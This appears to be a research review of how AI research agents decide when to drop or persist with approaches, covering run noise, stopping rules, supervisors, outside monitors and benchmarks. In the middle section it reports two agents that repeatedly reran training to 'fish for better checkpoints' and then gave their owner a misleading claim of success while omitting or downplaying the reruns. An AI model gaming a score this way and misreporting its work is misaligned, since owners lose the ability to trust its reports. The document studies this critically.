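Even without bugs, one run is weak evidence. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over eight runs was at least 0.0014 below the target, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. If an agent compares runs with and without a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001, the effect it is looking for is smaller than that standard deviation.

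| Runs with the change, and the same number without | Chance that the change looks harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 8 | 6% |

An agent that drops every idea that looks worse after one run would lose nearly three in ten improvements of this size. Testing every idea eight times would waste computing on bad ones. The stronger models usually ran borderline ideas three times, and eight times only when their estimate of the noise justified it. In many runs, the agent also found that it could reduce the noise with less computing by comparing two recipes from the same random starting point.

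The stronger models also went back to ideas they had rejected. Opus 5 resumed tuning one optimiser setting after the rest of the recipe had changed, and set a new record. When Fable 5 could no longer find gains from single changes, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps. These models could therefore sometimes recover ideas they had dropped too early, which is a large advantage over the agents in the shadow evaluations.

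| Model | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps in the whole run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 days |

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day, so the table shows favourable cases. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, which makes small gaps in the table unreliable. Fable 5 and Opus 5's lead is more secure because it held when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or output. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of that lead came from retesting, since these models may also be better at many other things.

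Newer models still drop sound approaches. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which came from a recent paper. Fable 5.1, which had probably seen that paper in its training data, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results.

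The original paper had already shown that SDPO could work, so the negative results were poor evidence against the method and suggested a fault in the implementation or settings. If Fable 5.1 remembered the published result, it had good reason to look for that fault, though it may still have been right to stop if the repair would have taken too much work.

Agents also stay within one family of ideas for too long. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Every run combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing important weights. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to search the literature for other ideas, but they rarely did. They settled on one approach early, often influenced by the code they had received, and then varied the details.

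Prime Intellect suspected a similar influence in its earlier experiments, such as those in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It thought the agents might have focused too much on other people's submissions, so it cut off internet access for the August runs. Even then, no agent found a fundamentally new method. The models may generate the same ideas first, whatever examples they have seen.

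Switching sooner might not have helped the ResearchGym agents. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of each paper's successful idea and ran the tasks again. On continual learning, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best older method. On a reinforcement-learning task, the component meant to generate training data never produced any. An agent that cannot implement a better idea gains little by switching to it, and may reject that idea too when its implementation fails.

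### Projects

The evidence on ending projects is the weakest, because few experiments leave the decision to the agent. Prime Intellect told its agents to "never stop", an instruction also used in Karpathy's loop. Trehan and Chopra built an agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but it rarely ran because people ended most of the failed projects themselves.

Agents that could stop working often stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues cite a leaderboard note from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, saying that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI found a related habit when it tested newer models on tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts,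 and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Relying on first attempts is a sign of stopping too soon, though completing an assignment with a known deliverable differs from investigating a hypothesis that may be false.

More time does not always help. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5's progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. They then gave its best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 of budget, but the results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

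Fable 5, by contrast, saved 280 steps on its first day in Prime Intellect's experiment and another 284 over the following week or so. A nine-hour limit based on GPT-5 would have prevented more than half of that improvement. Whether the later gains justified using eight high-end processors depends on the value of a saved step.

The agents that Owen and Bye tested could keep working until they succeeded or gave up. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved about 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training.

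Neither agent reported that it had failed. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. The research had in effect ended when the reruns began, but the agents kept spending and gave the owner a misleading claim of success. This is worse than quitting too late, because an owner who believes the claim may build on a useless method.

The shadow evaluations found no such deception. Both Opus 4.8 agents dropped attractive claims, reported negative results and documented their limitations. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty, although he rejected it. The difference may come from the models or the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, which can report a negative result, but Owen and Bye asked for a better score, which a failed technique cannot produce.

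A negative report can also be good research. The one successful attempt that Trehan and Chopra describe tested whether variation in the meaning of a model's answers could reveal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The method failed, and the resulting paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The paper's human reviewer credited it with identifying "a clear and reproducible failure mode", a much narrower claim than the TabPFN agent's conclusion that nothing could work.

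## Is the fault in the agent's judgement or in acting on it?

An agent may continue with a failing approach because it can't tell that the approach is failing, or because it can tell and continues anyway. A better test or a better model may correct the first fault, but neither will help much if the agent already judges correctly and doesn't act on its judgement. A rule in the harness can make such an agent stop, but only if the judgement that triggers the rule is correct.

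### A search tool that fails on purpose

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two faults in a small, controlled task. An agent had to answer a question that required two facts. It could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and it had eight actions, including submitting the answer. The researchers made the search tool fail silently by returning a paragraph that belonged to another question. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result on, or worked normally. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at the first useless result or if it never gave up.

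After each result, the researchers asked in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful. The question never appeared in the agent's own conversation, so it could not influence what the agent did next.

The researchers tested seven agents: three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the larger Qwen3-32B, a model trained to search called Search-R1, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Six of them called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Sonnet 5 is left out of that range because the researchers did not save most of its judgements. Four models could also recognise good results, calling a relevant paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1 dismissed most real results as well.

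Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. The exceptions were Search-R1, at 18%, and Sonnet 5. Qwen3-8B answered 1 question out of 292 and kept searching on the rest until it ran out of actions. Often the agent could have answered from memory. When the harness forced Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but when left alone it answered only one of them.

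Overoptimism about further searching does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B kept going. Zhang and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Qwen3-8B, however, did overrate continuing.

The agent has a better excuse for not stopping under the basic prompt, because it was not told that it had only eight actions or that a missing answer would count as wrong. An agent that believes it can search forever without penalty has little reason to stop.

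### Measuring what makes an agent stop

An agent's accuracy does not show why it stopped. Suppose one agent always answers at its sixth action, another waits until its last allowed action, and a third answers after five useless results. All three may get the same score on the same questions. But if the owner doubles the number of actions allowed, the agent that waits until the last one will take twice as many. If the tool recovers after four failures, the agent that always answers at its sixth action will stop just as it starts to get useful results.

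Testing whether an agent stops more often after a longer run of failures may not show whether it is responding to those failures. If the tool fails from the start, a longer run also means that more time has passed. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.5 on this test, although it ignored the results.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is:

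Δ = P(answer, if the agent judged every result so far useless) − P(answer, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. In the first run it judged all five useless, and in the other it judged only the second result useful. An agent that stops based only on how long it has run treats both runs alike, so its Δ is zero. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row answers only in the first run, so its Δ is positive. The published figures pool decisions made after three to six results. Even a simulated agent that followed the five-result rule had a Δ of only about +0.38, because it did not stop after three or four results.

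Without intervention, all four open models for which the researchers interpreted Δ had negative values, from −0.11 to −0.02, meaning they were more likely to answer if they had found something useful earlier. This can be sensible because the earlier find may contain the answer, so a negative Δ is not by itself a mistake. But in a separate analysis that allowed for earlier finds, each further useless result lowered the small models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points, whereas under a sensible stopping policy it would have raised that chance.

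### What changed when the prompt said more

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents the information they might have lacked. The table shows the results for two models, with success averaged over the six failure patterns.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-8B: Δ | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
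| Permission, plus the budget and a countdown | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Permission, plus the five-result rule in words | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Permission, budget and a price for each search | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Five-result rule enforced by the harness | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B quit too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, which lets the model think at length before it acts, had a similar effect. The model then answered 97% of questions when the tool failed permanently, up from 11%, but it also answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result when the tool would have recovered after two failures.

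Stating the budget made the small models put off answering until the budget ran out. When the tool always failed, 51–79% of their answers came at the eighth and last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many searches but got no more questions right.

Waiting until the deadline to answer can be rational if searches carry no penalty. In the basic stopping rule, the penalty c for another attempt is then zero, and even a tiny chance of recovery justifies one more search. The prompt that gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search is a fairer test. After five useless results, the small models could answer correctly about 15–17% of the time, so answering then was worth roughly 0.16 points. Two more searches before the deadline would lose 0.10 points, yet the small models still gave most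 of their answers at the last action.

Haiku 4.5 responded to the price differently, answering almost every question and getting 66% right, compared with 61% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. The evidence had little effect on when it stopped (a related contrast was +0.01), and part of the gain came from output-format repairs that the earlier runs lacked. Still, an agent that knows the deadline and the price can score well without using the evidence to decide when to stop.

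When the five-result rule was written into the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only partly, and the other two open models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the small models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not help either, so they had not merely lost count.

### A stopping rule in the harness

In the last condition, once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search tools so that the agent could only submit an answer. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku 4.5. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B typically answered at the sixth action, whether the budget was eight actions or sixteen.

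A positive Δ is built into this rule, so it shows only that the harness worked. In a more informative control condition, the harness acted on random signals, with "useless" as frequent as in the agent's own judgements. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 3.5 points, compared with about 6.5 under the real rule, so more than half of its gain came from being made to answer at all. Almost all of Qwen3-8B's gain depended on acting at the right time.

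The rule also had an advantage over the agents. The researchers chose the threshold of five by trying several on practice questions, and in the main experiment a tool that was going to recover always did so within three failures. Five useless results in a row therefore almost certainly meant a lasting breakdown, but nobody told the agents that. When the researchers let the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29% through false aborts, in which the harness ended the search just before it would have worked.

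Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. Even so, without the rule, it searched until its actions ran out on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule took effect in a parallel run. The rule raised its success rate with a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%, but by only 2 points over all six patterns, too small a gain to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

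### From a broken tool to a failing hypothesis

These experiments are most informative about research failures that resemble a broken search tool, such as a dead link, a stalled job or a database that keeps returning the wrong records. The agent can see such a failure in the result itself, whereas a disappointing experiment can have several causes.

Judgement got worse as the failures became more realistic. The open models called the tool's output useless 84–97% of the time when it returned other paragraphs from the same question's set, and 76–97% of the time when it returned pages on the right subject with the key sentences removed. A research result can be much more misleading than these pages, and few agents see the same clear failure five times.

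Stopping also differs in this task, because the agent gave up on the tool and guessed from memory, whereas a research agent would switch to another approach or report failure. One variation came closer to research by giving the agents a slower backup tool that always worked. When the main tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%, and Llama's success rate fell to 5%. The backup tool was enough to get Qwen3-32B, the stronger open model, to switch, but a research agent seldom has a ready alternative.

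### Can models tell a good research idea from a bad one?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

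The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human experts would match them on 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5 was therefore only just above chance, and the other models scored close enough to chance that guessing could explain their results. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both are among the leading models on general tests of agents' abilities.

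Some of the errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models tested.

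The human standard is less reliable than it looks from the 77% figure. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question. The benchmark keeps the clearest cases, and its labels record which proposals researchers liked, not which projects succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both have judged better with more time and information.

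Models do no better at spotting flawed methods. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested them on 327 machine-learning proposals that human experts had also rated. On average, the models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals. With a harsher prompt, they caught about 85% of them, but a score combining accuracy on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49 to 57 out of 100, presumably because the models now rejected many sound proposals too. The prompt made them stricter but not much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Similarly, permission to answer made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, but not at the right time.

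Models did somewhat better in a test with real outcomes. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven language-processing papers and forecast whether each would pass a threshold. A separate agent then attempted all of them. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate for every experiment, but this did not clearly help the models choose among experiments. Their top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke could not show that they did better than always taking the experiment written first.

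These benchmarks test judgements that the decision to drop an approach depends on, such as whether a test is sound and whether another approach is worth more, but none requires a model to drop an approach after a series of failures. Today's models are too unreliable at these judgements for their verdict alone to justify ending a project.

### When repeated runs settle on the same path

An agent's internal signals might show that it has settled on an idea too soon. Mehta and Datta of Snowflake AI Research looked for such a signal in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026). They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from the same collection Zhang and colleagues used. For each question, they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally, at the fourth step of the ten runs.

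When the hidden states were more alike, the runs later varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Much of this was because the runs had read the same text. Similarity between the texts predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. The correlation disappeared on hard questions.

The study does not show that agents commit too soon, despite its title. The runs were about as similar internally on the 21 questions where they mostly agreed on a wrong answer as on the 62 they usually got right. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability, not correctness, and say they never observed an agent reject a correction because it had already settled. Telling the agent to commit to one strategy reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with a neutral instruction of the same length,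 but did not improve accuracy. An owner could use a monitor built on this measure to detect that an agent has settled, but not to decide whether to make it reconsider.

### Which fault fits which task

When a failure is visible in a single result, the agent's main fault is failing to act on its judgement. The agents in the search experiments recognised useless pages almost every time but kept searching. A simple count in the harness did stop them. The same remedy should work for repeated error messages and stalled jobs, where a harness or a separate supervisor can check the facts.

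Agents sometimes fail in this way on scientific tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that proposed a chemical structure and predicted its spectrum. The structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological datasets. The agents often noticed that it was missing, but Claude agents still gave enough of the original answers to earn 77% of the benchmark's credit. Some may have reasonably relied on prior knowledge of biology, but the agents often kept the original answer even when the researchers had reversed the evidence.

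Other failures look the same from the outside but begin with a wrong diagnosis. In one case from the same collection, an agent running a molecular simulation mistook a directory for a file. It blamed the heating rate for the resulting trouble and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors. A rule that forced it to act on its own judgement would only have made it change the heating rate sooner.

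Both faults occur in long research projects. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts at open scientific problems by nine agents. Some agents accepted results after checks too weak to support them, which is a fault of judgement. Others recognised that they had missed a requirement but recorded the shortfall instead of fixing it. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents reviews that named the main flaws, and the agents did much the same.

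An agent can also state the right doubt and then argue it away. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its artificial data. The agent wrote in its log that the data might be harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility with irrelevant arguments. An earlier, easier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy. Counting the doubts in the log would not have helped here, because the agent had already dismissed the important one.

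Seeing contrary evidence is not enough either. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), agents that started from a wrong hypothesis could become less accurate even as they opened more documents that contradicted it.

When an agent decides whether to drop a hypothesis, judging badly is probably a larger problem than failing to act on its judgement. The TabPFN agent acted quickly on its verdicts, but it based them on weak tests. An enforced rule would not have helped that agent, and one with a low threshold could have made a similar agent quit even sooner.

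## Who should make the call: the agent, a supervisor or a fixed rule?

If an agent drops hypotheses after weak tests, its harness could make it harder to leave a direction. If the agent carries on after clear failures, the harness could force it to stop. Researchers have reported gains from both measures.

### Holding agents to a direction

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to keep agents from abandoning a line of inquiry too soon. Their system, Station, simulates a research community of six agents, three based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent receives an update and replies once per tick. The agents choose their own directions, send experiments to a coding assistant, and publish papers in a shared archive.

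One agent becomes the Supervisor and can no longer run experiments or publish. Every other agent must send it a proposal and commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor is instructed to approve most first proposals, reject almost all early requests to change course, and never suggest a direction. Negative results and bugs do not count as reasons to leave, but a missing software package does if the work is impossible without it. After 60 ticks, an agent may extend its project or propose a new one. The Supervisor therefore has little to decide, because the agent picks the direction and a fixed rule sets the earliest time it can leave.

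Every 50 ticks, each agent must also pause to review its recent work in the role of an outside human expert, which Du and Chung call Meta Reflection. GPT-5.5 writes the review even if the agent normally runs on another model. Station draws the prompt at random from a pool of eleven. Under one prompt, the agent considers whether it has written off a whole class of methods because of a single run. Under another, it considers whether it is hopping between directions or stuck in one, and must draw up a policy for when to switch. Meta Reflection can therefore push an agent to leave a line of inquiry or to stay with it.

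### What Station's agents found

Du and Chung gave agents the research questions of three conference papers, without the findings or internet access, and counted how many of each paper's 10 to 12 main findings the agents reported with evidence. For comparison, they gave the same questions to OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, which searches a tree of possible experiments. Both had at least as much experiment time as Station used on average. Every system had three runs per question.

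| Research question | Station | Station without Supervisor and Meta Reflection | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 57.9% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language-model outputs have a simple shared structure? | 70.4% | not tested | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store the past? | 41.9% | not tested | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
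| Average | 62.7% | – | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Holding agents to their directions accounts for less than half of Station's lead. On the planning question, Station without the two mechanisms that do this still recovered three times as many findings as the best rival run on any model. The mechanisms added about 18 percentage points, or two of the eleven findings. Du and Chung removed them only together, in three runs on one question, so we can't tell which of them helped.

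Removing them also cut the average time an agent spent on one direction from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks, though some of that difference follows from a rule that forbids leaving before 60 ticks. Similarly, agents deepened or validated their existing direction after 71.7% of 92 reflections, but the Supervisor would have stopped many of them from doing anything else.

The findings the agents missed without the mechanisms are more informative. The original paper located the game-playing agent's plans in its internal signals, then altered those signals to see whether the plans changed. Without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station's agents kept looking for more signals and less often tested whether altering them changed the plans. The mechanisms therefore seem to have helped agents follow up a success. This is weaker evidence that agents should persist after failures, which was the TabPFN agent's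 problem.

The rival systems may not have needed a hold either. Under its prompt, Codex Multiagent-v2 also could not finish before a minimum experiment time, but it had to redirect agents to a revised hypothesis or another approach if a route failed. Du and Chung's reading of the records suggests that the rivals hampered their later work by choosing unsuitable signals to study early on. A rule against changing direction could have made the problem worse.

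### What the hold costs

The Supervisor protects weak directions as firmly as good ones. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings are one person's view, and they exclude the proposals that overlapped with the paper, which were presumably among the better ones. But a 60-tick commitment takes up 40% of the longest time an agent can stay in Station, which is a lot of time to lose on a poor proposal.

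Station also has no rule for ending a project that has stopped producing results. By tick 100, when most agents had had time for little more than one commitment period, it had recovered 61.2% of the findings. By tick 300 it had recovered 62.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The last 200 ticks may have produced discoveries outside the three papers, but the ratings give little reason to think those were valuable.

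An agent that keeps investigating can still be misled by a poor test. In another Station run, the agents studied how a model's preference for cats passes to a second model trained on digits that the first one generated. The transfer failed when the add-on weight matrices used in training were large. The agents investigated further and found that training only the early layers restored it, and Du and Chung confirmed this with four other animals. However, they cite later work by Lawrence Feng in which the dependence on matrix size disappears with enough data and a learning rate suited to each size. The agents' remedy worked, but the failure it fixed depended partly on their settings.

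### A monitor that can reopen a run

In many harnesses, the agent can end the project by writing a final report and stopping. Once it has stopped, it no longer reads its prompt, so an instruction there cannot restart it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) therefore puts the decision to stop in a separate program.

This monitor starts the agent and controls its terminal. It waits until an experiment has finished and the result files have stopped changing, then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, a separate language model. The judge assesses whether the agent has met the task's written requirements and whether to intervene. The monitor then stays silent, sends a correction or tells the agent to continue. The run counts as finished only when the monitor records it as finished, even if the agent has already submitted its final report.

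Srinivasan and Paragiri tested the monitor on a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. In one run, the agent had apparently finished, but the monitor made it try combinations of changes it had skipped. None was good enough, and the run ended with the original model as its answer. In another, the agent tried to stop at a version whose score was within noise of the original, but the monitor made it continue.

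The clearest result concerns the choice between two versions whose overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, were not meaningfully different. The first lowered the accuracy score for northern forests by 0.086, the second by only 0.004. The judge rejected the first despite its higher overall score. A monitor that used only the overall score would have had no basis for choosing between them or for deciding whether the search was complete.

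The evidence for the monitor is thin. Srinivasan and Paragiri rely mainly on a single run that the monitor certified without problems, and they do not report how often the monitor changes an outcome. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without it. The judge used the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so it may make the same mistakes. It is unclear how much a second copy of a model helps, because the figures on escalation between peer agents conflict.

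Still, checking requirements, as the monitor does, is better than checking whether any budget is left. In the shadow evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working until its money ran out, yet its tests stayed too weak. A monitor that checks requirements can let an agent stop early with a well-supported negative result, provided that the requirements allow one. The wildfire task's requirements had to allow one because the permitted data left out lightning and human ignition, so a clean improvement may have been impossible.

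### Counting steps without progress

A fixed rule can also prompt a change of approach without a judge. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in CostAda, a harness for problems such as packing circles into a square. A language model writes candidate programs, and an automatic evaluator scores each one. Each run has a budget of $1 with GLM-5 or $5 with GPT-5.4.

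After each step, the harness calculates the gain g of the new score f over the previous best score y:

g = max((f − y) / max(|f|, |y|, 1), 0)

If g is no more than 0.0001, the stagnation counter goes up by one. Otherwise it returns to zero. The harness then compares the counter with a limit:

limit = max(⌈6(1 − ρ)⌉, 4)

Here ρ is the share of the budget remaining, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The limit is four steps while more than a third of the budget remains, then five, then six once less than a sixth remains.

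When the counter reaches the limit, the harness checks whether the remaining budget covers a call for advice and two ordinary steps to test it. If so, it prompts a model for three new tactics and tries each at most twice. If none of them raises the best score by more than 0.001 on the same scale as g, the harness continues ordinary search for at least two more steps before prompting the model again.

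CostAda also counts money, because one failed step can cost several times as much as another. When at least half the budget remains, the harness requests advice after only two steps without progress if recent unproductive steps have cost as much as the advice is expected to cost. In one run with GLM-5, the counter reached four at step 6, and advice costing $0.0084 led to a 7% gain at the next step. At step 17 the counter was only at two, but the last two steps had cost $0.0277, more than the $0.02 the harness allows for advice, so it requested advice immediately. Another gain followed at step 20.

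The counter never ends the run, which continues until the agent has spent its budget or taken 100 steps. The counter's patience threshold rises as money runs out, which makes sense because a new tactic is worth less if the agent cannot afford to develop it.

Averaged over three runs, CostAda's final solutions were better than those of two rival harnesses on all 16 combinations of problem and model. But CostAda also differs from them in how it divides its budget among groups of candidates. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that kept the stagnation counter but removed the spending trigger and the affordability check. On circle packing with GLM-5, this version's best solution so far had an average quality of 0.85 over the run, compared with 0.95 for the full system. They did not test a version without the counter, so the counter's own contribution is unknown.

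A limit of four failed steps in a row would be too low for a rule that dropped the approach altogether. If a sound approach produces an improvement on one step in five, four steps in a row will all fail 41% of the time. Such false alarms do little harm in CostAda because each leads only to a call for advice, which usually uses 1–2% of the budget, and a few tests.

### Permission to return no answer

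In mathematics, a false proof can take an expert days to check, so an agent that admits failure saves its users work. The simplest way to get an agent to do this is to ask. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Huang and Yang tell the model not to guess if it has no complete solution and to present only partial results it can prove.

Their harness applies a fixed rule rather than relying on that instruction. The model repeatedly checks and corrects its proof, and the harness accepts a proof that passes five times. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tested the same harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reports that the harness ends the attempt without a solution after ten failed checks in a row.

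*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which divides the work among three subagents. A generator writes a proof, a verifier checks it, and a reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. The verifier can reject proofs, but Aletheia gives up and returns "no solution" only when it reaches that limit.

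Feng and colleagues found that a model often notices flaws in its proof when it checks the proof separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. If the second explanation is right, an agent that has spent days on a hypothesis is a poor judge of it, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning should do better.

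The results depend heavily on how good the verifier is. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right. On 700 problems listed as open from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, an earlier version returned 212 answers. Experts could grade 200 of them and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed and only 13 correctly solved the problem Erdős had meant. The filter still saved the experts from going through all 700 problems, and they graded about 15 answers for each useful one.

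Aletheia also attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose proofs mathematicians had found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers treated this first round as an informal experiment and did not grade the answers. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) had experts assess two runs with different underlying models. Each run answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered, either reporting that it had found no solution or running out of time. Most experts judged four of the first run's answers and five of the second's to be correct, and each of the six problems had a correct answer in at least one run.

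The second run also produced a proof for one of the four unanswered problems, but a separate check with another prompt, used in addition to the verifier, rejected it as wrong.

Other AI systems solved two of the problems that Aletheia left unanswered. A system from the coding company Cursor solved one without human help, and an OpenAI model solved both with some human guidance. Aletheia's failure to answer them was therefore due to the agent's own limits and is not evidence that the problems were too hard for AI.

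The size of the attempt limit also matters. Aletheia's most valuable success was Problem 7, which mathematicians had listed as open until shortly before. It took about ten times as much computing as any problem Aletheia had previously solved. A limit based on those earlier problems would have stopped the agent before it found the proof.

### Why a hold and a forced exit can both help

Station's agents tended to move on to easier questions before they had followed up what they had found, so they did better when the rules made it harder to leave. The search agents made the opposite error of staying too long, so they did better when the harness made them answer after five useless results.

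The feedback also differed. A useless page is easy to recognise, but a failed experiment means little if the test was weak. If an approach starts with a 40% chance of being workable and the test detects a workable approach half the time, two failures cut that chance by more than half. The same cut takes five failures at a detection rate of 20% and twenty at 5%. A limit of five failures would therefore be generous for the first test and much too strict for the last.

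| System | When the rule applies | What the agent must do | Feedback | Cost if the rule is badly set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | The agent asks to switch before 60 ticks | Stay | Its own reading of the experiments | Up to 60 ticks on a poor direction |
| Outside monitor | The agent stops with requirements unmet | Continue | Scores overall and by region | More spending for the same answer |
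| CostAda | Four to six steps bring no gain | Try new tactics | An exact score after every step | A call for advice and up to six tests |
| Aletheia | The attempt limit passes without an approved proof | Return no answer | The verifier's opinion | A solvable problem left unanswered |

A rule that can end a line of inquiry for good therefore needs a higher threshold than one that only prompts the agent for new ideas. Holding an agent to one direction for a set period also does less harm in a group. When one Station agent is stuck with a poor direction, the others can pursue better ones, but a lone agent makes no progress until the period ends.

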